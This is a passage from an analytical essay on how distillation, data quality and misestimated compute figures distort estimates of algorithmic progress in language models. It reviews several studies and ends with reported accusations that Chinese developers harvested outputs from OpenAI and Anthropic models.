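Distillation within a family could also distort k. If a family's small models learned from its largest, they would perform better than expected for their compute, and capability would seem to rise only slowly with compute. A lower k turns the same improvement over time into a higher rate. Llama 3.1 shows this pattern. The researchers are suspicious of that family's results but had no strong reason to exclude it, because to their knowledge Meta did not distil its smaller models.

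Of the recent estimates, the 6× is the closest to frontier progress, because a developer that sets a record usually has no stronger outside model to learn from. The most efficient models include small ones, which are more likely to have been trained on another model's outputs without disclosure. The gap between 6× and 9× could easily be noise, given overall ranges of 1–50× and 3–40×, so it may not reflect the contribution of distillation.

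### Sixteen or sixty

Scher estimated the fall in compute more directly, by combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages 10 benchmarks. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line through those models to get the yearly fall in compute. The average of the slopes, weighted by how much Scher trusted each one, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60×. The median slope is 16×. After considering other evidence, Scher expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

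The separate slopes range from about 2× a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000× a year at a score of 45, and each line has at most eight models. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but nobody found an improvement of that size in a week.

Critics therefore objected that the result depends on inefficient starting models. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods when they trained Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Almost any competent successor to such a model will look like a breakthrough. The critics wanted separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

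The results support only part of this. Without the two models, the weighted average falls from 57× to 44×, while the median, which is the safer figure, stays at 16×. The main analysis also leaves out many closed models because their compute is too uncertain. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model at Grok 3's level and may have needed less compute. If it did, the line should start lower and fall less steeply.

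If the share of models trained on other models' outputs rose from zero to 100% over two years, distillation would need to provide a saving of (16/3)², or about 28×, to raise a rate of 3× a year to 16×. Raising it to 60× would require a saving of 400×. Both are well above the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers plausible, so distillation can't be the whole explanation for either rate.

Reasoning training may well explain much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, yet each FLOP seems to have produced a far larger gain than a FLOP of pretraining. Adding the two kinds of compute together hides this difference. Reasoning models also use more compute on every answer, which the training figure doesn't include. Many small models learned to reason from a teacher's traces, so the contributions of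 reasoning and distillation overlap.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate the trend. The index includes tasks for AI agents, which hardly any developer trained for in 2023, and later developers may have trained with these benchmarks in mind.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, much as expected from a rate of 60×. But the Qwen team distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B from larger Qwen3 models, so the comparison confirms that catch-up was fast in this case but doesn't show that better algorithms caused it.

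### Developers with a "secret sauce"

Another way to analyse the list is to let each developer have its own level of efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Their equation is

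log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(F) + period + developer + model

All models released at about the same time share the period term, and the model term is what remains. A term t corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(t/0.79).

The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, which corresponds to 7.5× more efficiency than in the first period, which ended in autumn 2023. The effect for the period in between is 0.70, so by these estimates all of the shared improvement had arrived by mid-2024, though the standard errors are large enough to hide some later progress. A steady rate of about 3.5× a year is therefore a poor summary of these figures.

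The developer effects are much larger. Nvidia and Microsoft are estimated to be about 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible ingredients of a developer's secret sauce, along with good data and engineering skill, so a company that distils from a rival gets credit for the rival's compute. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Nvidia is known for shrinking larger models, which fits this explanation. Among the bigger models in the data, every other major developer is ahead of Nvidia.

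A borrowed gain can end up in any of the three terms. If all developers take up distillation at once, the gain raises the period effect. If one developer uses distillation for all its models, the gain raises that developer's effect. If a developer uses it for only some of its models, the gain goes into the model term. The model term is also large. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and date.

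Distillation can greatly distort a trend, as one of the paper's results shows. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to about 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. By the usual formula, that much compute would train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, far too few to build such a model from scratch.

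Nvidia didn't build it from scratch. It cut down Nemotron-4 15B, a model it had already pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, and used the original as a teacher to repair the smaller network. Pretraining the original took

6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

which is nearly six times the compute of Flan UL2. The 50-fold fall therefore compares a whole training run with the last step of another. It is a fair description of what Nvidia had to spend on one more small model, but it isn't evidence that algorithms improved 50-fold. The regression attributes the improvement in about equal parts to shared progress and to Nvidia's secret sauce.

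### Falling prices

Prices can substitute for the missing compute figures, because every company that sells access to a model has to publish its prices. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5× to 10× a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, to exclude the effect of competition on profit margins, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3× a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms.

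That 3× happens to match the figure from the 2024 paper, but it measures a different quantity, the compute needed to run a model. Byrnes thinks the main cause is the distillation of ever better large models into small ones. As the large models improve, a small model, which takes less compute to run, can pass thresholds that used to require a large one.

This is plausible, since distillation is good for making smaller networks, but Byrnes doesn't measure the effect. A developer can also get a cheap, capable model without a teacher, by training a small network on far more text than is efficient. Either method would lower the price, but might not reduce training compute.

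The estimates differ in what they measure and in how they handle students:

| Estimate | Result | Kind of progress | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3× a year | Average trend in pretraining | Hardly any existed |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | About 6× a year | Closest to frontier | Dropped where known |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | About 9× a year | Closer to catch-up | Dropped where known |
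| Scher | 16× to 60× a year | Catch-up | Kept on purpose |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 7.5× over the whole period | Average trend on a knowledge test | Kept, and spread over three terms |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3× a year | Catch-up in the cost of use | The main cause, according to Byrnes |

### When developers choose compute to suit their methods

The formula for the omitted variable assumed that students use as much compute as other models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines what happens when the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its training runs are related. Keeping only the data term of the scaling law, and taking logarithms, gives

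ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and Y is the year. β is the benefit from more data, β_year is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data, and ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of that year's trend. The rate of progress is β_year/β. Nobody outside the developer's company observes ε, so researchers leave it out.

If companies with better methods also use more data, a researcher will credit their success to the data, and so overestimate β and underestimate the rate of progress. If companies with better methods use less data, because they can succeed with less, the researcher will underestimate β and overestimate the rate of progress.

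Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. When the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% if it was −0.5. The exact sizes of these errors depend on an assumption about how much developers differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

A gap between two estimates of β also hints that the bias is real. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's fit to public models gave about 0.04. Estimates of progress divide by β, so they could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the size of the models in its dataset.

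Whitfill doesn't discuss distillation, but the argument applies to it directly. A student is a model with a high ε, and the developers with the most reason to distil are those with little compute. Suppose a leader trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and in the same year a follower uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a distillation multiplier of 4, so the two models get the same score. A researcher who compares them will conclude that four times the compute brings no benefit. If enough pairs on the list look like this, almost all improvement will seem to come from the passage of time.

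This inflates the measured rate in addition to the effect of a rising share of students. Ho and colleagues avoid much of it by estimating k within families that share a recipe. The bias could also run in the opposite direction. The richest companies can afford the largest internal teachers and the most synthetic data, and if they gain the most from distillation, estimates will attribute to compute some gains that came from the teacher. Nobody knows which of these two biases is stronger.

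Whitfill suggests either looking for events that changed how much compute a developer used but not how good its methods were, or running experiments. Experiments that vary the data and the model separately avoid the problem because the researcher chooses the compute.

### Dropping the known students

The simplest remedy is to remove distilled models from the list, as Ho and colleagues did. This works if researchers can recognise every student. Suppose they recognise only half of the students in the worked example. By the second year every model on the list is a student, so the models they keep are all students, and the measured rate is still 4×.

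The estimate isn't much better in a less extreme case. If the share of models that are students rises from zero to 60% in two years, the measured rate is 3.0× instead of 2×. Removing half of the students lowers their share to 43%, and the measured rate is still 2.7×.

Public information often doesn't reveal which models are students. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, for example, OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, which Ho considers possible, then o3 should come off the list even though it looks like pure frontier progress, but outsiders would know this only if OpenAI disclosed it. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the training of many models is undisclosed, as Scher points out, and reports similar results with the known students put back in. That could mean that distillation matters little, or that the list contains so many unrecognised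 students that removing the known ones barely changes the results.

Even if developers fully disclosed their training data, a yes-or-no label for training on other models' outputs wouldn't fit a model like DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose web data included some chatbot answers. Counting the tokens from other models doesn't solve this, since even a few thousand examples can have a large effect.

A stronger model can contribute to training data without writing any of it. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small model from early 2026 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that this divides roughly into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data. The data is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages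 chosen by a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings. People wrote most of the pages, but a model far stronger than nanochat helped to select them, so some of the 8× may be borrowed from that model. A researcher who excludes distilled models would almost certainly still include nanochat.

Removing students can also push the measured rate of progress below the true one. A developer that distils may have made real improvements in architecture and training method too, and excluding its models removes those improvements along with the borrowed ones.

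### When the compute figures are wrong

All of these methods also take the compute figures as given. Companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, but in December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some had used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan also said that public estimates had typically been too high.

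The total includes RL and other later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Overestimating a leader's compute makes frontier progress look slower and catch-up progress look faster. Suppose a leader reaches a capability level with 10²⁶ FLOP, but a database lists 4 × 10²⁶. The leader then looks only a quarter as efficient as it was. If the database has the right figure for the leader's model from two years earlier, the measured yearly rate of frontier progress will be half the true rate. Now suppose a follower reaches the same level a year after the leader with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute needed fell 4-fold, but it appears to have fallen 16-fold. An outsider could easily attribute the extra factor of 4 to distillation.

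A constant error would do less harm, because the estimated yearly rate of frontier progress would be the same if every compute estimate for every leader had always been four times too high. Kaplan's disclosure is mainly about 2026 models, which are newer than any in these studies, so it doesn't show how wrong the studies' figures are. But most compute figures for closed models are outside estimates of the same kind.

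It does cast doubt on one conclusion of Mertens and colleagues, that more compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Kaplan takes nearly the opposite view, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Part of the disagreement may come from the compute figures. The leading model in the regression is GPT-4.5, with a compute figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and it is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the much newer GPT-6 Astra.

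If the true figure were a tenth of that, and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute's contribution to the rise in log-odds since Llama 2 would shrink from 2.9 to about 2.1. GPT-4.5 would also look far less wasteful. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai and still found that compute was the main source of progress among the best models, so the error can't fully explain that finding.

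Low training compute doesn't prove better algorithms either. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The compute total for a single training run doesn't include compute used to generate synthetic data or train an internal teacher. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which it released later. If a company uses such a model as a teacher, the released student's training compute can stay below 10²⁶ FLOP regardless of how much the teacher took.

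## Experiments that vary the data and the model separately

Researchers who train the models themselves know how much compute and what text they used. They can take an old and a new recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and an old and a new body of text, and train a model on each of the four combinations with the same compute. If replacing only the old text improves results much more than replacing only the old recipe, most of the gain came from the data.

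Zyphra blogger Beren Millidge suggested an experiment like this in 2025 and strongly expected the data to matter more than the model. Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. For example, Qwen3's architecture and training setup are almost the same as those of Llama 2, a much weaker Meta model from 2023. A model the size of GPT-4 trained on GPT-3's text would be far worse than GPT-4, but nobody has released one, so people credit the improvement to scale or algorithms.

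Millidge relies on experience in the field and offers no measurements. The comparison suggests that data matters more than algorithms. But Millidge describes Qwen3's training text as full of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that text's value came from the models that wrote it.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han, who found the multipliers of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model design, ran a version of this experiment. They used seven published recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the open model OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is heavily filtered from a crawl of the whole web.

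The training runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss depends on the text and so couldn't be used for the comparison.

They also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted the scores with

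score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect + remainder

The recipe and corpus effects explain 88% of the variance, so better text helped old and new recipes by roughly similar amounts. The remaining 12% includes noise as well as any effects of particular pairings, since each combination was trained only once.

The two multipliers can't simply be multiplied to get the combined gain. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 text directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text, and found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Even when the effects on scores add up, the multipliers can be multiplied only if each tenfold increase in compute raises scores by the same amount for every combination of data and model. The ranking of data above model design is more reliable than any estimate of their shares of the total.

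The benchmarks also affect the result. The Pile, a later collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that its variety helped little on OLMES, which mostly tests ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal or medical knowledge.

Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply their numbers to leading models. Small networks have little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may benefit from more text even if much of it is poor. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it many times. Many improvements in model design matter mainly because they keep huge training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that a small run can't show. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and everything after pretraining, including RL, which they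 think produced many of the gains of the previous two years.

### Gains that grow with scale

The grid excludes two of the largest algorithmic improvements by design. It doesn't measure the change from older designs to transformers, because every recipe in it is a transformer. It also doesn't measure the discovery of the best balance of parameters and tokens, because Patel and Han chose the best balance for each recipe. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied both changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025.

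They began with ablations, which remove one improvement at a time to see how much worse a model gets. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17×, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44×, and a change in where the network normalises its internal values 1.87×. These gains overlapped, so reversing four improvements together caused a loss of only 1.33×, compared with the roughly 3.5× expected from the separate results.

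They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes on the same web text. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remainder fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's multiplier:

M(C) = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage is about 15× for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 10,000× for a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

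The second change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. A 2020 scaling law led them to make networks too large and train them on too little text, and the "Chinchilla" study corrected this in 2022. The correction matters more in larger runs. In the first version of the paper, the total gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP was 21,400×. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributed a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction contributed a factor of nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add, the two changes account for 91% of the total.

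The researchers extrapolated the total gain to about a million times the compute used to train their largest transformer. That model had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The first version of the paper estimated a total gain of 6,930× from 2012 to 2023, and a later revision lowered it to 3,360×. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the revised total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed at their measured values for 10¹⁶ FLOP.

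Published results from larger runs suggest a smaller advantage. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which Josephson co-wrote, estimates the transformer's multiplier at 20 to 50 from translation experiments with about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fitted curves imply roughly 150 to 300 at the same compute. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the designs compared with the transformer differ. But Sanderson and colleagues also found in their own experiments that the effect of some techniques depended on scale, making small models worse and only matching the baseline in larger ones.

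### Which residual each one explains

Scale-dependent gains are the main alternative to data as an explanation of the residual because, as Byrnes argued, they can look like new progress when developers only train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of increasingly large modern transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant 2× advantage, and therefore shows no progress, when compared with an ordinary transformer.

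One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that this affects the older estimate of 3× a year. That estimate uses many transformers of different sizes from the same years, so the statistical fit should separate the effect of compute from that of time. But compute and release dates rise together in the data, as the commenter also notes, so the fit separates the two effects poorly.

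The two explanations probably apply to different estimates. Ho and colleagues' older figure, a gain of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023, measures loss on fixed texts, which better training data improves only slightly. Scale-dependent changes can explain most of that gain. The revised total of 3,360× leaves about 6.5× unexplained, which may come from data, better tokenizers or many small improvements. The newer estimates use benchmarks, where data matters much more. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year also uses families of transformers to measure the benefit of compute, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM should already count as compute.

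Neither explanation includes a measurement of distillation, but the work on scale makes distillation a more likely cause when a small model improves quickly. If the largest algorithmic gains are small at low compute, they can't explain that improvement, which is more likely to come from better data, RL or text from a stronger model.

### Byrnes's estimate for nanochat

Byrnes attributed 8× of nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2 to better data, 5× to better learning algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and better use of it. Andrej Karpathy, who built nanochat, credits all four factors in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* but doesn't divide the saving among them. Byrnes's numbers are guesses, but Patel and Han's experiment, at a scale similar to nanochat's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, gives similar numbers for data and model design.

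Commenters on Byrnes's essay object to several parts of this account. One points out that large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, so better use of hardware can have contributed little. Another adds that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPU chips, which programs tend to use efficiently. If Byrnes's 2.5× for better hardware use is too high, another factor must be larger, because the product still has to be 600.

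Another objection is that the studies of model design tested only a few techniques. A commenter listed more than a dozen others in recent Chinese models and credited one, the optimiser Muon, with a gain of about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the period up to 2023, before most of these came into use. Byrnes raised the estimate for algorithms in response to such comments.

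The same commenter also notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth as much compute. The commenter takes this as evidence of undisclosed improvements in method. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can determine which explanation is right, because the models differ in both data and method.

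nanochat's public records include one switch of data that comes close to a controlled test. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy replaced the FineWeb-Edu collection with Nvidia's ClimbMix in March 2026, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a multiplier of about 1.4. Three earlier replacements had made the model worse. Karpathy also changed the model's size in March, so not all of the gain need come from the text. The noise is considerable as well. In seven identical runs on ClimbMix, only four models beat GPT-2's score, although the average did.

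Other objections concern how improvements are categorized. One commenter would count synthetic data as an algorithmic improvement because better algorithms produce it, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Another notes that a program filtered FineWeb-Edu, so any gain from that text comes partly from the filter.

### Human text chosen by a model

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict these scores. They ran the classifier over the whole collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

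*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the instructions to Llama with small changes for other languages. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, its third for introducing key ideas from school curricula, and its fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. Penedo's team chose the school level because Llama might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

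Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. But the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting text from Reddit and general web pages. "Quality" here partly means similarity to school material, which also appears in the tests.

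UltraFineWeb, the 2025 text in Patel and Han's grid, depends on models in more ways. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Their examples of good text included pages that language models had scored above 4, educational text that language models had written, and real textbooks. They chose among possible examples by adding each kind to the last stage of a one-billion-parameter model's training and checking whether its benchmark scores rose.

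They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each collection:

| Training text | How pages were chosen | Average on nine English benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Fixed rules and removal of duplicates | 42.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier trained on Llama's scores | 44.6 |
| UltraFineWeb | Classifier trained on mixed examples, tested by training a model | 45.9 |

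Llama's scores alone produced almost two thirds of the improvement from FineWeb to UltraFineWeb. The 12.0× that Patel and Han attribute to data therefore includes some contribution from language models. Some chatbot text may also have entered the data directly, because the pages that Llama scored came from a web crawl in early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

The size of the benefit also depends on how long a model is trained. In another comparison by Wang and colleagues, training on FineWeb-Edu gave a higher score than training on FineWeb on one common-sense test after 8 billion tokens, but after 380 billion, FineWeb gave higher scores on that test and two others. This supports Patel and Han's warning that strict filtering may help less in larger runs.

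The usual compute figures omit the compute used to choose the text. Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours, while nanochat's first record run took about 24. If the average page had 1,000 tokens, scoring pages with Llama took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than nanochat's whole training run. Many developers can use the finished collection, so each one's share of this compute may be tiny.

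This gain is less clearly borrowed capability. Llama wrote none of the pages, and people can recognise a good school text without it. At the $1 to $10 that Lambert estimates for a human judgement, people could have scored the same pages for about $0.5 million to $5 million. If their scores would have produced an equally good filter, using Llama saved money and time but gave the student model nothing that human raters couldn't have. No one has published that comparison for FineWeb-Edu. The argument would be much weaker for a filter that had to recognise correct research mathematics.

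### A grid with a third axis

To separate borrowed gains from other improvements in data, researchers would have to add a third axis to Patel and Han's grid, for what a teacher contributes. The starting text should come from web pages crawled before ChatGPT's release, so that it contains few chatbot answers. Each step along the axis would then let the teacher do more:

| Teacher's role | Training text |
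|---|---|
| None | Old pages chosen by fixed rules or human raters |
| Selection | Old pages chosen by the teacher |
| Rewriting | The same pages in the teacher's words |
| Writing | The teacher's answers and reasoning traces on the same subjects |

Every student has to train on the same number of tokens and the same mix of subjects. Otherwise a student might improve only because the teacher's text had more mathematics in it. Some students should train on repeated human text, since a developer who runs out of good pages can repeat them instead of generating more. Patel and Han list this choice as an open question. After pretraining, every model should go through the same RL, which would show whether a teacher's traces still help once a student can learn from its own attempts.

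Two recipes, two collections of human text and four roles for the teacher make 16 combinations. Training each combination three times at each of Patel and Han's five compute budgets would take about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one pass of fine-tuning for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Finding the best model size for each combination would multiply that several times. But models this small can't reason well enough to use long traces, so some runs would have to be much larger. One run of 10²² FLOP for each combination would add 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for the 30-billion-parameter model in the first worked example.

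The experiment also needs teachers of different strengths, because only students that can surpass their teacher show what happens at the frontier. Researchers could train a weak teacher with 10²⁰ FLOP and give its text to students trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. If the text mainly passes on abilities the teacher already has, the text's multiplier should shrink towards 1 as the students surpass the teacher. A better optimiser should keep its multiplier over the same range. If the text's multiplier also held steady, synthetic text would help leading developers as well as followers, and it would make sense to count the gain from it as frontier progress.

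## The public cases and what the evidence shows

Nobody has published an experiment like this on a leading commercial model, so the public debate about distillation relies on accusations. American companies and agencies describe what they found in account records, and the accused companies mostly don't answer. The records mainly show whether a developer collected a rival's outputs. They provide less evidence of how the developer used them, and almost none of how much its models improved.

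### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The first prominent case came in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI models' outputs. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also spoke publicly about DeepSeek that month. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks released records that an outsider could check.

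DeepSeek gave its fullest reply alongside its *Nature* paper, where it denied deliberate copying. The denial covers only V3-Base and R1, but later accusations also concern newer models.

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Wildeford, OpenAI described attempts to go well beyond collecting answers and recreate the whole process of training a model. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes the memo's accusation against DeepSeek employees, which is more specific than the 2025 accusation because it links the requests to the company.

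OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the House Select Committee on China was already sympathetic. According to the committee, its chairman, John Moolenaar, describes distillation as theft and co-sponsored a bill against it.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, posted on 23 February 2026, it attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 accounts it calls fraudulent. An exchange is one request and its answer, so a long coding session can contain many.

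Anthropic based the attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same customers. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations.

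In June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* gives the total as 28.8 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made a wider accusation, naming seven Chinese developers. The table shows both reports, with daily averages calculated from the second.

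| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
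| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | | |

The totals can't be used to rank the developers because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose those two weeks, which may have been unusually busy.

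The two figures for Alibaba can't be added either, because the periods they cover overlap. According to Lawfare, the June letter covers 22 April to 5 June. If both counts are right, there were at least 122 million exchanges in the last eight weeks of the later period, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the traffic more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

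No outsider has confirmed any of these numbers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* calls the earlier ones "provider-reported allegations", even though SCSP, an American think tank that focuses on competition with China, has no obvious reason to play them down.

### What the exchanges were for

An exchange with a model doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Anthropic thinks Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the published totals don't show how many.

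Other exchanges produced judgements instead of text to imitate. Zhipu used Claude to grade answers, filter training data and clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. It also collected solutions to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and its practice tasks for RL. A good programming assistant can help engineers build a better model even if the model never trains on the assistant's outputs. Estimates of progress would also count this gain as software progress, and excluding distilled models from the data would not remove it.

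Anthropic's most specific allegation about how the collected text was used is that Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't fully explain how it knows, but some developers seem to have revealed their plans by asking Claude for help with them. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write the program that prepared the distillation data and then start and monitor the training runs. Anthropic could have seen that work in its own records, which makes it better evidence that the text was used for training than a large number of requests would be.

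The evidence against MiniMax in the September report is weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, and infers that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges for training. The inference is plausible, especially after February's accusations, but a reseller could also want only the revenue.

### The American government's accusations

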